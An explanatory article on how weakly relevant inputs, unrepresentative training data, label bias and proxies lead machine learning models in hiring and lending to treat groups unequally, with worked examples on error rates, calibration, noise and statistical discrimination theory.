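# How weakly relevant inputs and unrepresentative training data lead machine learning systems to discriminate

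## What it means for data to be irrelevant or unrepresentative

Machine learning builds a computer program from past cases instead of written rules. The program, or model, learns statistical patterns in those cases and applies them to new ones. Such models help banks decide who gets a loan, employers decide whom to interview, and welfare offices decide whom to investigate. In any of these settings, a model can serve one group of people worse than another, even if nobody intended it and the data doesn't include race, sex or age.

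Two faults in the data can lead a model to discriminate. The recorded facts may have little to do with what the model predicts, either for everyone or for some people. Or the past cases it learns from may leave out some groups or represent them poorly. Most later writers start from the account of these faults by Solon Barocas, who studies the ethics of data analysis, and the lawyer Andrew Selbst. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) presented it to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces American law against job discrimination. They posted the longer version, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, in 2014 and published it in the California Law Review in 2016. The law professors Kim and Eisler (2026) still cite that article on how data mining discriminates.

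### A model that ranks job applicants

The *Introduction* to the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives a toy example of a hiring committee that knows each applicant's college grades and interview score. These two facts are the inputs. The firm also has records of past hires, with the same two facts and each person's average performance review after two years. The review is the label, the outcome that the model learns to predict. The records of past hires make up the training set.

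The simplest model is a weighted sum:

score = a + b × grades + c × interview

Training means finding the values of a, b and c that best fit the old records. The computer squares the gap between each past employee's predicted and real reviews, then picks the values that make the sum of these squares as small as possible. If past employees with high grades got good reviews, b will be large, without anyone having to specify that grades matter. The firm then scores and ranks the new applicants and takes everyone above a cutoff.

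Counting is easier with a yes-or-no label, so from here on an employee either did well or did not, and the score estimates the chance of doing well. *Classification*, a later chapter of the same book by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes the best possible score as a lookup table that holds, for every combination of inputs, the share of people with that combination who do well. The best cutoff is 0.5 if a bad hire costs the firm as much as a missed good one, and higher if a bad hire costs more.

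The lookup table illustrates both data faults. Everyone in the same cell gets the same score, however much they differ in ways the firm did not record. Weakly relevant inputs make the cells too big. An unrepresentative training set leaves some cells empty or nearly empty, so the model has to estimate their scores from people in other cells.

### Inputs that cannot tell people apart

Barocas and Selbst call the first fault a problem of granularity. Their example is the reputation of an applicant's university, which employers give enormous weight although it may reveal very little about whether the applicant can do the job. Suppose 100 applicants come from colleges that the firm has barely heard of, and 30 of them would do well. If the model has only reputation to judge them by, it gives each a score of 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.5, the firm rejects all 100. The score is correct for the group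 as a whole, but it does not distinguish the 30 who would do well from the other 70.

This harms both the applicants and the firm, whatever groups the applicants belong to. It also affects some groups more than others because, as Barocas and Selbst point out, members of some protected classes (the groups that discrimination law covers, by race or sex for instance) graduate from the famous universities at lower rates than other people do. A larger share of them therefore falls into the big cell of applicants whom the firm cannot tell apart. They differ in skill as much as anyone else, but the firm would need more detailed data to see those differences.

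A weakly relevant input does little to predict the outcome, either for everyone or for the members of one group. The group version is easier to miss, since an input can predict well on average and still be nearly useless for a minority. In the lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas tests for this by asking whether the inputs capture the relevant variation *within* each group. If they do not, discrimination can be "an artifact of statistical reasoning", even without a prejudiced manager or an unrepresentative dataset. Collecting records on ten times as many past employees would not help, because the new records would contain the same uninformative input.

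An employer could judge applicants more accurately with more detailed information, such as a work sample or a skills test. But this information costs money to collect, while the university's name on a CV is free, and the employer may decide that the extra accuracy is not worth the expense. Barocas and Selbst leave open whether that saving justifies judging some people less accurately than others. They also note that some recruiting companies had already used new public sources of data to find skilled people in overlooked populations, making their clients' workforces more diverse. The university example is an illustration without figures, so it does not show how large the effect is in real hiring.

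### Past cases that leave people out

A training set can be inadequate even when every input is relevant. According to *Introduction*, a model needs enough examples to reveal subtle patterns, enough variety to cover the different forms that cases take, and reliable labels. An employer's files often lack variety. The firm may have turned away members of some group for years, or never recruited where they live. Some people also leave fewer digital traces for a recruiter to find. Boston's Street Bump app had a similar problem. It collected pothole reports from sensors in residents' phones, so the data overrepresented the richer parts of town, where more people owned smartphones.

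A group is underrepresented when its share of the training set is smaller than its share of the people the model will be used to assess. Even a training set that mirrors the population contains fewer members of a small group than of a large one, so the model may have too few cases to learn from for the small group. The records on a group may also have more gaps and errors than those on other groups.

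Almost no employer can avoid another gap in its data, because it knows how people performed only if it hired them. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for people who were approved in the past. If a firm used to hire only the most exceptional applicants from some group, its performance data for that group covers only a few unrepresentative people.

A model can predict less accurately for a group with few cases in the training data because training minimises the total error over all cases. Barocas and Selbst give the example of older employees who excel at a job but have different credentials and backgrounds from the many younger ones who also excel. If 950 of 1,000 past employees are young and 50 are old, a change in the model's weights that slightly improves predictions for each young employee can reduce the total error even if it makes predictions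 much worse for each old one. The model then relies on the traits that distinguish good young employees.

The example assumes that the two groups differ in what predicts success. If good older employees looked just like good younger ones on paper, a model trained on the 950 young records would work well for older employees too. *Classification* makes the same point: if two groups are alike in every way that matters to the task, more data on one benefits both equally. Counting each group's records in the training set is therefore not enough to predict harm.

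Sometimes the groups differ so much that the same input predicts opposite outcomes for them. *Introduction* describes websites that tried to block fake accounts by looking for unusual names. An unusual name is a little suspicious in a culture where most people share a small stock of names, but where names are often unique, a common name is more likely to be fake. A model trained mostly on data from the first culture will learn a rule that is backwards for the second. A more flexible model could in principle learn a separate rule for each, but with few examples from the second culture, it may learn patterns that appear in those examples only by chance.

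The usual test report may not show any of this, because it gives only one figure for overall accuracy. A model could be wrong about all 50 of the older employees and still have a respectable accuracy of 95 per cent across the full 1,000.

### Two other faults: label bias and proxies

People often group these two faults with label bias and proxies as "biased data", but the four need different repairs.

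Label bias means that the recorded outcomes are themselves systematically wrong, to the disadvantage of one group. A manager who marks down disabled employees for work as good as their colleagues' produces biased labels. So does an employer who trains a model on its old hiring decisions after years of rejecting graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges. The computer has no way of knowing. It takes the label as the truth and learns to reproduce it. (A hostile workplace is a slightly different case, as Barocas and Selbst observe in a footnote: the hostility may really lower people's performance, and then the review is accurate about the work and misleading about the worker.)

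Label bias is harmful because ordinary testing cannot detect it. A firm tests a model by comparing its predictions with old records it kept out of training, but those records have the same biased labels. Learning the manager's prejudice therefore raises the model's score.

Adding inputs to make up for weak ones can make predictions worse when the recorded label is a poor measure of the true outcome. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows this for models that predict crime but learn from arrests. For example, two people might have identical arrest records, but one lives where the police patrol heavily. The patrols explain part of that person's record, so if neighbourhood itself has little to do with offending, that person has probably offended less than the other. But the patrols also make that person's next arrest more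 likely. Including neighbourhood therefore raises the predicted risk of arrest, when the estimate of actual offending should fall. The paper's rule is to leave out an input if, given the other inputs, its correlations with the recorded label and the true outcome have opposite signs. It shows that this often happens with inputs that are only weakly related to the true outcome.

A proxy is an input that reveals membership of a protected group. The standard example in hiring is the distance from home to work. Evolv, a company that built tools to predict which employees would quit, found that distance was among its best predictors. It also knew that distance can track race closely in segregated cities, so it dropped the input, but other companies kept it.

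Deleting race or sex from the data leaves their proxies in place. Many inputs are each slightly correlated with the group, and together they can identify it with high accuracy; the textbook calls these redundant encodings. A firm can't simply delete every proxy, because many are also relevant to the decision. For example, the age at which a person began to program is correlated with sex in our society, but it is reasonable to ask a programmer about years of experience. Barocas and Selbst admit there is no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation with the group is too strong, or how much relevance excuses it.

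This leads to their most useful distinction, between models that are "not good enough" and models that are "too good". A model with coarse inputs or a skewed training set is not good enough. It makes mistakes that a better model would avoid and that also hurt the firm. A model that relies on an accurate proxy is too good. The proxy reflects a real difference between groups, often one that past exclusion created, and a more accurate model would only capture that difference more sharply. Label bias is hard to place in this scheme, because a model trained on biased labels is not good enough but will pass every available test.

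The remedy depends on the problem. Weak inputs call for new kinds of information, and underrepresentation calls for more cases from the missing group. Label bias calls for a different label, which may be hard to find. Customers' prejudices can affect even the number of sales an employee closes, which looks more objective than a manager's review. With an accurate proxy, there is no error to correct, so the firm has to decide whether to stop using the input or to change the conditions that make it predictive, by offering more training or a more family-friendly workplace. An input can also have more than one of these problems. University reputation, for example, is both a weak input and a proxy.

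### Three meanings of a discriminatory output

A model's output can be discriminatory in three senses: it contains more mistakes about one group, it selects one group less often, or it breaks the law. A hypothetical table shows how output can be discriminatory in one of the first two senses but not the other. The table covers 100 applicants from each of two groups and assumes we know how all of them would have performed, which no real firm could know.

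| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: would do well | Group B: applicants | Group B: would do well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The groups are equally able, with 50 people in each who would do well. If the firm hires only those who score 0.8, its selection rate is 40 per cent for group A and 10 per cent for group B.

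A false negative is a person with the predicted trait whom the model misses. In group A the firm misses 18 of the 50 who would do well, a false negative rate of 36 per cent. In group B it misses 42 of the 50, or 84 per cent. A false positive is a person without the trait whom the model flags. The firm flags 8 of the 50 in group A who would do badly, a false positive rate of 16 per cent, and 2 of the 50 in group B, or 4 per cent. In hiring, false negatives hurt the applicant. In lending and fraud detection, the predicted trait is usually a bad one, default or fraud, so false positives do the harm.

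These rates depend on the cutoff, but AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a score ranks people regardless of the cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who would do well scores higher than a randomly chosen person who would not, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is 0.79 for group A and 0.61 for group B. Most of group B is in the middle row, where the score does not distinguish between people.

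Calibration instead measures whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. Here, 80 per cent of the people who score 0.8 do well in both groups, and the other two rows also match, so the model is perfectly calibrated. This is not very reassuring because, as *Classification* explains, ordinary training tends to produce scores that are roughly calibrated for each group without any special effort, provided that the model can infer group membership from the inputs.

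If the firm lowers the cutoff to 0.5, the advantage shifts to group B, and the firm hires 60 per cent of group A and 90 per cent of group B. The same score, with the same lack of information about group B, hurts that group's members when jobs are scarce and helps them when jobs are plentiful.

Equal error rates do not guarantee equal selection either. Suppose 60 of 100 people in one group would do well and 30 of 100 in another, and a model finds 80 per cent of the good workers in each and wrongly passes 10 per cent of the rest. It selects 52 people from the first group (48 rightly, 4 wrongly) and 31 from the second (24 and 7). The share of those selected who go on to do well also differs, at 92 per cent against 77. That is a matter of arithmetic. If p is the share of a group who would do well, t the fraction of them the model finds and f the fraction of the others it wrongly passes, then

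share of those selected who do well = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

If t and f are the same for both groups and neither is zero, a different p must give a different answer. *Classification* proves the general result that when groups differ in p, no more than one of these three criteria can hold, except in degenerate cases such as a perfect or a useless score: equal selection rates, equal error rates, and calibration within each group. In the table, however, p is the same for both groups, so no theorem forces the gap. It comes entirely from how poorly the score separates the members of group B.

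Equal selection rates can also hide differences in error between groups. If a company hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other, it will hire more unsuitable people from the second group, which will later seem to have performed worse.

Unlawful discrimination is a separate question. American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is formal or intentional, from disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. Under a common rule of thumb, a selection rate below 80 per cent of another group's is a warning sign, and in the table group B's rate at the higher cutoff is 25 per cent of group A's. But the gap alone is not illegal, and the employer can still argue that the model predicts performance on the job. Closing the gap does not guarantee legality either, since doing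 so by setting a separate cutoff for each group is, according to Barocas and Selbst, legally disputed. The doctrine is also changing. *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources*, a list on the website of a US civil rights coalition, includes a presidential order of April 2025 and a Justice Department rule of that December rescinding parts of its regulations on discrimination in federally funded programmes.

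Whichever measure a firm or a court prefers, the counts don't show what caused them. Group B's scores might cluster at 0.5 because grades and interviews carry little information about its members, or because the firm had hired too few of them for the model to learn which of their grades and interviews were informative. The table would look the same in both cases, so the firm would not know whether to pay for a better test or for more records.

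## Theory: when inputs say less about some people

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) shows how to trace a group's extra mistakes to their sources by applying a standard statistical result about prediction error to each group separately.

### Three sources of error

Suppose the firm drew many training sets of the same size from the same population and trained a model on each. The models would differ a little because their training sets would contain different people. For any combination of inputs, such as B grades and a good interview, the firm could then compare the models' average prediction with the best possible prediction, which is the average outcome in that cell of the lookup table.

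Noise is the spread of real outcomes around the best possible prediction. Model misfit is the distance between that best prediction and the average of the models' predictions. It arises when the chosen type of model can't express the true pattern, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Statisticians call this misfit "bias", a term unrelated here to prejudice. Variance is the spread of the individual models' predictions around their average.

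For squared errors, the three add up exactly. Say that people with B grades and a good interview get an average review of 7 out of 10, with a variance of 4, and that the models predict 6 on average, with a variance of 1. The expected squared error is then 4 + (7 − 6)² + 1 = 6. Averaging over everyone in a group gives

error = noise + misfit + variance

and the gap between groups A and B is the absolute value of

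(noise of A − noise of B) + (misfit of A − misfit of B) + (variance of A − variance of B)

Differences in noise and misfit can cancel out. If group B has 3 points more noise than group A but 3 points less misfit, the gap in their error rates is zero. A firm that compared only the error rates would not notice that its inputs are less informative about group B and that its model fits group A less well.

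Chen and colleagues match each part of the gap with its own remedy.

| Source of the gap | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | How much the inputs leave undetermined | New inputs that tell these people apart |
| Model misfit | How far the type of model is from the true pattern | A more flexible type of model |
| Variance | How much the model depends on the sample it happened to learn from | More cases, above all from the group with few |

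Adding inputs can reduce the noise, but adding records or using a better model cannot. To find out which inputs to add, Chen and colleagues suggest sorting people into clusters, for instance by occupation or diagnosis, and comparing the groups' error rates within each cluster. A cluster where one group's error rate is much higher is a good place to look for a relevant fact missing from the data.

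The three parts are harder to measure than to define. A firm can estimate variance by retraining its model on random subsets of its records. To measure noise directly, it would need many people with identical inputs, but hardly any two people match when a model uses dozens of inputs. Chen and colleagues point out that no estimate of noise is guaranteed to converge without assumptions about the data. They also leave label bias aside, so an "error" here is any disagreement with the recorded outcome, even if the record is wrong.

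When decisions are yes-or-no, noise can partly offset misfit. Suppose 60 per cent of the people in a cell would do well, so the best decision is to hire them all. That decision is wrong for 40 per cent of them, and this error is the noise. A model that rejects them all is wrong for 60 per cent rather than 100, because it is right about the 40 per cent who would not do well. Chen and colleagues account for this by giving noise and variance weights that can be negative. The weighted parts still add up to the total error, but the weight on the noise depends on the model, so the three parts do not separate as cleanly as they do for squared errors.

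### Why better training cannot remove a difference in noise

The most important consequence is Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1. If the noise differs between two groups, a model can have the same expected error for both only if someone supplies new information or adds misfit or variance that the best possible model would not have.

The best possible model has no misfit or variance, so the gap between its errors for two groups equals the difference in noise. If the noise differs, a model with no gap must have some misfit or variance to offset that difference, which makes it less accurate than the best possible model. Suppose the best predictions have an average squared error of 20 for one group and 50 for the other. A firm could close the gap by learning more about the second group, or by worsening its predictions for the first group until their error rises by 30 points.

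According to Chen and colleagues, most methods for making algorithms fair trade a difference in noise between groups for a difference in misfit or variance. The researchers accept this trade only where the model is already close to the best possible and nobody can measure anything further. They argue that randomising some patients' severity scores to even out the errors would be unethical in a hospital.

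Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, turned the same idea into a benchmark. They calculated an upper limit on the accuracy any classifier could reach under a given fairness requirement, even with unlimited data and computing power. A method that falls short of this limit has room to improve, but the limit depends only on the data. A 2022 survey had counted nearly 400 methods for reducing algorithmic bias, and the leading ones that Wang and colleagues tested already came close to the limit on the standard datasets. But the methods became much less effective when one group's records had more missing values than the other's, as one would expect from Proposition 1, since a missing value provides no information.

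The group with more noise need not be the minority. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, predicted the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their age, using American census data for 2018. Knowing a worker's age could reduce the prediction error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white ones, compared with guessing the average for everybody. They therefore doubt that one should compare groups in raw units of error at all. Their alternative measures what fraction of the achievable improvement each group gets:

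relative improvement = (error of the guess − error of the model) / (error of the guess − lowest possible error)

A standard method, which minimises the largest shortfall in raw units, gave non-white workers 82 per cent of their possible improvement but made predictions for white workers worse than the simple guess. Maximising the smaller of the two groups' fractions of possible improvement gave both groups 57 per cent. This second criterion doesn't require a model to predict equally well for both groups when the inputs are less informative about one of them. But it takes the inputs as given, so a firm could score well on it while knowing very little about one group.

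People may object less to an accuracy gap when they think it comes from noise. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems that were more accurate for one race than for another. Participants accepted the gap more readily if they attributed it to the inherent difficulty of the task, and less readily if the hospital had collected unbalanced data. The sample was small and drew heavily on people around one university and on data science groups, so it is weak evidence about the public. The distinction is also less clear than it looks, because noise is always relative to the inputs, and people choose the inputs. A tumour that is hard to see on one kind of scan may be easy to see on another, so a gap that looks inherent may only reflect information that nobody recorded.

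### A test that is noisier for one group

Proposition 1 concerns average errors and doesn't show who gets the job. Economists studied that question in the 1970s through the theory of statistical discrimination, which explains unequal treatment by employers' imperfect information, without assuming that they dislike the group. Edmund Phelps proposed the best-known model in 1972, and Aigner and Cain restated and criticised it in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977).

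Each applicant has a true quality that the employer can't see and a test score that equals the true quality plus random noise. An employer who knows this will not take the score at face value, since a very high score is probably part skill and part luck. The best estimate lies between the score and the average of the applicant's group:

estimate = (1 − w) × group average + w × score

w = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

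The weight w is the reliability of the test. It is 1 for a perfect test and close to 0 for a useless one.

Suppose true quality follows the same bell curve in two groups, with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of 5 for group A and 10 for group B. The variance of quality is 100, so w, the weight on the score, is 100/125 = 0.8 for group A and 100/200 = 0.5 for group B. A score of 70 gives an estimate of 66 for someone in group A and 60 for someone in group B. A score of 30 gives an estimate of 34 in group A and 40 in group B. On average, strong members of group B therefore get lower estimates than equally strong members of group A, while weak members get higher ones.

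Phelps had mostly assumed the opposite, that the test was more reliable for Black workers than for white ones. Aigner and Cain found this assumption unappealing, partly because the Scholastic Aptitude Test, used for American college admissions, had predicted the college grades of Black students less reliably than those of white students.

They also denied that the model showed economic discrimination against a group. The estimates average 50 in both groups because the gains of group B's weak members offset the losses of its strong members. If employers pay people their estimated worth, the two groups earn the same on average. In *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, Onuchic (2022) distinguishes two meanings of the term. Individual-level discrimination means that people with the same score get different treatment because of their group. Group-level discrimination means that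 equally productive groups get different treatment on average. Unequal noise always produces individual-level discrimination, but it produces group-level discrimination only if the reward is not simply proportional to the estimate.

### Who loses places

Job offers, loans and college places are all-or-nothing decisions made with a cutoff. When inputs are noisier for one group than for another, the cutoff leads to unequal outcomes for the groups.

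Suppose the employer wants people whose true quality is 60 or more. In each group, 15.9 per cent of applicants meet that standard. If the employer accepts everyone whose estimate is at least 60, it accepts 13.2 per cent of group A and 7.9 per cent of group B, because the estimates for group B cluster more closely around 50 (their standard deviation is 7.1, against 8.9 for group A). To reach an estimate of 60, an applicant from group A needs a test score of 62.5 and an applicant from group B needs 70.

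If the employer is less selective and wants people of quality 40 or more, who make up 84.1 per cent of each group, a cutoff at an estimate of 40 admits 86.8 per cent of group A and 92.1 per cent of group B. More of group B is admitted because its estimates are bunched closer to the average, which is also why fewer of its members passed the higher cutoff.

Many employers would apply one raw-score cutoff to everybody without adjusting for noise, either because they don't know the test is noisier for some people or because using a different cutoff for each group looks unfair and may be unlawful. With a single cutoff of 62.5, group A's share stays at 13.2 per cent and group B's rises to 18.8 per cent, which is more than the share who are qualified. This happens because the noise gives group B more extreme scores in both directions, and a high cutoff selects people whose scores the noise happened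 to raise.

| Rule | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Mistakes about A | Mistakes about B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants 60, accepts estimates of 60 or more | 13.2% | 7.9% | 8.6% | 13.3% |
| Wants 60, accepts scores of 62.5 or more | 13.2% | 18.8% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| Wants 40, accepts estimates of 40 or more | 86.8% | 92.1% | 8.6% | 13.3% |
| Wants 40, accepts scores of 37.5 or more | 86.8% | 81.2% | 8.6% | 15.8% |

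The error rate is the share of everyone in a group who are either qualified but rejected or unqualified but accepted. Weak inputs give group B a higher error rate under all four rules, but it loses places under only two. Which group loses places depends on how high the cutoff is and whether the decision-maker allows for the noise.

The table also illustrates Proposition 1. When the employer wants 60 and relies on its estimates, it rejects 36 per cent of the qualified people in group A and 67 per cent of those in group B. Lowering the score required of group B from 70 to 62.5 reduces that group's figure to 41 per cent, nearly the same as group A's. But half of the people it then accepts from group B are unqualified, and its overall error rate for the group rises to 15.8 per cent. Rejecting everyone in group B would give almost the same error rate, 15.9 per cent, because that is the share of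 the group who are qualified.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves that this pattern holds beyond this example, for any two groups whose true quality follows the same bell curve. A single raw-score cutoff favours the group with the noisier scores when it selects fewer than half of all applicants, and the other group when it selects more than half. A decision-maker who allows for the noise favours the opposite group in each case.

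They also prove that selecting the same share of each group always raises the average quality of the people selected, compared with using a single raw-score cutoff. In the example above, with groups of equal size and a raw cutoff of 62.5, the average true quality of those admitted is 61.9, and equal shares would raise it to 62.2. The gain is small, and an employer who already adjusts for noise correctly would not get it from a quota.

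If a model's inputs reveal who belongs to group B, and it has enough training cases, it will learn to give the score less weight for that group. Without that information, it will learn one compromise weight for everybody, which amounts to a single raw-score cutoff. Whether a noisy input keeps a group out or lets in too many of its unqualified members can therefore depend on whether the other inputs contain a proxy for group membership.

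Aigner and Cain had described an extreme form of the high-cutoff case. If a test measures ability perfectly for white applicants and not at all for Black applicants, and employers hire only people they expect to be above average, they hire half the white applicants and none of the Black applicants. *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) describes a model by Cornell and Welch in which competition for jobs strengthens the effect. One group can send employers more signals of its ability than the other, and as the number of applicants per job grows, the probability that this group gets every job approaches one.

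Noise can also create the differences in quality that the example left out. In a model by Lundberg and Startz, which Fang and Moro also review, workers decide how much to spend on training before they apply, and the amount worth spending is proportional to w. With the weights above, members of group B would invest only five-eighths as much as members of group A, because employers would credit them with only half of any skill they gained. They would then be less skilled when they applied, so an employer who paid them less would be judging their skill correctly.

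Aigner and Cain still doubted that noise explains most discrimination in the labour market. They also considered employers who dislike risk and so pay less to workers they are unsure about. This discount would have had to be perhaps 10 to 30 per cent to explain the pay gaps of the time. They thought that was too large, because big firms can absorb a few bad hires, less cautious employers would bid up the wages of undervalued workers, and someone would profit from designing a better test. These are good reasons for scepticism about wages, but they apply less well to yes-or-no decisions, where a rejected applicant often can't offer to accept worse terms. Aigner and Cain thought the cutoff model was more relevant to college admissions than to the labour market.

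### When the groups also differ on average

Noise in the inputs can make a model's average error differ between groups even if the noise is the same for everyone, as long as the groups' averages differ. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, studied a model with unlimited data, correct labels and equal noise. If the model isn't given people's group membership, it pulls its predictions for everyone towards the overall average. Its predictions are then too low on average for the group with the higher mean and too high for the other. If noise makes up a fifth of the variance in the scores and the groups' means are 10 points apart, their average errors differ by 2 points.

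Telling the model each person's group removes that gap but creates another, because the model now pulls each person's estimate towards the average of their own group. With a weight of 0.5 and group averages of 40 and 60, two people with a true quality of 60, one from each group, would get estimates of 50 and 60 on average.

Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, showed that a model can disadvantage qualified members of a group even without data on who belongs to it. This happens when the inputs, such as income and savings, account for the average difference between the groups. Reich tested the idea on an American household survey, using people's assets, debts and income to predict whether they would report being able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. About 93 per cent of people with more than a high school education reported that they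 could, compared with 89 per cent of the others. The model had no data on education, but among people who later reported being able to pay, it approved a smaller share of the less educated than of the more educated at every cutoff.

### The objection to collecting more

If noise is the problem, the remedy is more information. Many people will find that alarming, because a new input may be a proxy for race or sex, or may be something private that the lender shouldn't know.

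Under the formula for w, the less an employer knows about an individual, the more weight the best estimate puts on the group. With no score at all, w is zero and everybody in the group gets the group's average, which is a stereotype. Khani and Liang prove that a trained model likewise relies more on group membership, if that is one of its inputs, when the other inputs are noisier. Keeping information from a model therefore doesn't make it neutral, because proxies are less useful to a model that has good information about the person.

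Forcing the model to ignore the group difference also increases its error. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026) derives the smallest extra error that any predictor can have when the gap between its average predictions for two groups is reduced. This minimum grows with the square of the reduction, so it is a quarter as large for closing half the gap as for closing all of it. For a model of what students know, the extra error comes mostly from overestimating the students who are behind, who could then miss the extra teaching they need.

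The objection about intrusion is harder to answer. Reich tested the remedy, which she calls affirmative information, by giving the model many more facts about the less educated applicants. Its average squared error for them fell from 0.098 to 0.092. At every cutoff, borrowers repaid a larger share of the loans than under a rival scheme that only lowered the approval threshold for this group. Once the simulated lender had adjusted its cutoffs to each scheme, the extra information also led it to lend to more of the less educated people who would repay, except where it was very lenient. But it was the less educated applicants who had to reveal details such as whether their families had enough to eat, how they were made up and which social programmes they used, and the error fell by only about 6 per cent. Reich also notes that somebody has to pay for such data.

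Better information does not always increase a group's admissions. In the worked example with the lenient cutoff of 40, giving group B a test as good as group A's would cut group B's admissions from 92.1 to 86.8 per cent. Most of those who lost their places would be unqualified, but the share of qualified people turned away would also rise slightly. If the recorded label is a poor measure of the true outcome, an extra input can make predictions of that outcome worse, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed for arrests.

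These objections apply more to some inputs than to others. Aigner and Cain suggested designing tests for each group that would be equally reliable, much as employers already tested foreign workers in their own languages. Repeating a test can also make scores equally reliable. If the errors are independent, averaging four scores for each applicant in group B would halve the noise from 10 to 5, making their estimates as accurate as those for group A. This would take more of the applicants' time but would not require intrusive personal questions.

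## Theory: when the training set leaves people out

A model can have informative inputs for everyone and still make poor predictions about one group because of the cases it learned from. The training set may contain too few members of the group, or many who are not typical of it. It may also record outcomes only for people who were approved in earlier decisions, which is the selective labels problem. Collecting more records in the same way helps only when the problem is too few cases.

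### When a group's share matters

Suppose the only input is whether an applicant holds a certain certificate, and half the people in each group hold it. In group A, 80 per cent of holders do well in the job, compared with 20 per cent of non-holders. In group B the rates are reversed, perhaps because its best workers learn the trade on the job instead of on a course. A firm trains one model on 900 past employees from A and 100 from B.

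| Past employees | Number | Did well |
|---|---|---|
| A, with certificate | 450 | 360 |
| A, without | 450 | 90 |
| B, with certificate | 50 | 10 |
| B, without | 50 | 40 |

Of the 500 holders, 370 (74 per cent) did well, compared with 130 (26 per cent) of the 500 others. The model therefore learns to prefer holders, a rule that is right for 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B.

Training on equal numbers from each group closes the gap in accuracy but leaves the model no better than a coin toss for anyone. With 500 people from each group, 250 of the 500 holders did well, and so did 250 of the 500 others, so the certificate now predicts nothing. Accuracy rises from 20 to 50 per cent for B and falls from 80 to 50 per cent for A. With only 300 members of B among the 1,000, holders still do better overall (62 per cent of them succeed), so the firm still prefers them and is still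 wrong about 80 per cent of B.

The firm needs a model that can interpret the certificate differently for each group. Adding group membership to the weighted sum is not enough, since that only raises or lowers all of B's scores by the same amount. An extra term for certificate holders in B would work, and so would a separate model for each group. Either would be right for 80 per cent of both groups, and the original 100 records from B would be ample to train it. The trouble was model misfit, which more data cannot cure. (Like separate cutoffs, a model of this kind may be unlawful.)

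If the certificate had meant the same thing in both groups, leaving B out would have done no harm.

Most real groups are somewhere between these extremes. Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022), in *Bias-inducing geometries*, studied this range using an artificial population in which each group has its own correct rule and the researchers control how similar the rules are. They derived the accuracy of a trained model with methods from statistical physics and checked it by simulation. A single model for both groups favoured the majority most strongly when the rules differed and the minority was small. When the rules were similar, the shared model was usually more accurate for the small group than a model trained only on that group's cases. A group whose members vary more needs more cases, so equal numbers did not guarantee equal accuracy. A group with only 10 per cent of the data could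 get more accurate predictions than the majority if its members were sufficiently alike.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues suggest a compromise between using one model for both groups and using a separate model for each. The firm trains two models but adds a penalty that grows with the squared difference between their weights. The models are independent if there is no penalty and become the same if it is very large. The firm can choose the size of the penalty by testing.

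Many developers now start from a pre-trained model, which converts each image or text into a list of numbers, and train only a final step on their own cases. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, prove a limit on how much the mix of groups can matter there. Among people with the same outcome, let ε measure how differently the two groups' lists of numbers are distributed, from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they never overlap. If a developer trains the final step on two different mixes, then for each group

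change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

The mix hardly matters when ε is small, unless it changes overall accuracy. A large ε allows a big effect but does not guarantee one. In the certificate example, 80 per cent of the successful people in A and 20 per cent of those in B hold the certificate, so ε is 0.6. The limit is then above 100 per cent, so it does not rule out an effect of any size.

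### How error falls as cases accumulate

Suppose the firm gives group B its own model and must learn from its files whether most of B's certificate holders succeed. In fact, only 20 per cent do. If the firm goes by the majority of holders on file, its chance of learning the wrong rule is 20 per cent with one holder, 10 per cent with three, 2 per cent with nine and practically zero with 50. This is variance, and it means that applicants' prospects depend on which few people happened to work at the firm before them.

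Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, showed this dependence by training 100 models to predict reoffending, each on a different random sample of the same records. All 100 made the same prediction for one person but split evenly on another. With a different type of model, the researchers found this arbitrariness to be about equal across racial groups in the reoffending data, but greater for men than for women in a dataset on incomes.

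Even when inputs affect outcomes in the same way in two groups, data on one group may not make up for missing data on the other. Suppose experience affects performance identically in groups A and B, but nearly everyone in A has under five years of it and nearly everyone in B has over 20. A model can then learn little from A's records about how 25 years compare with 20. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2022) proves a limit for groups whose inputs overlap this little, when the model will judge equal numbers from each. In the worst case, the model's error above that of the best possible rule falls no faster than one over the cube root of the number of minority cases, whatever the training method and however many majority cases there are. Halving that limit takes eight times as many minority cases. Real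 patterns are often easier to learn than the worst case. If performance rises in a straight line with experience, for example, a model can extend the line from A to B.

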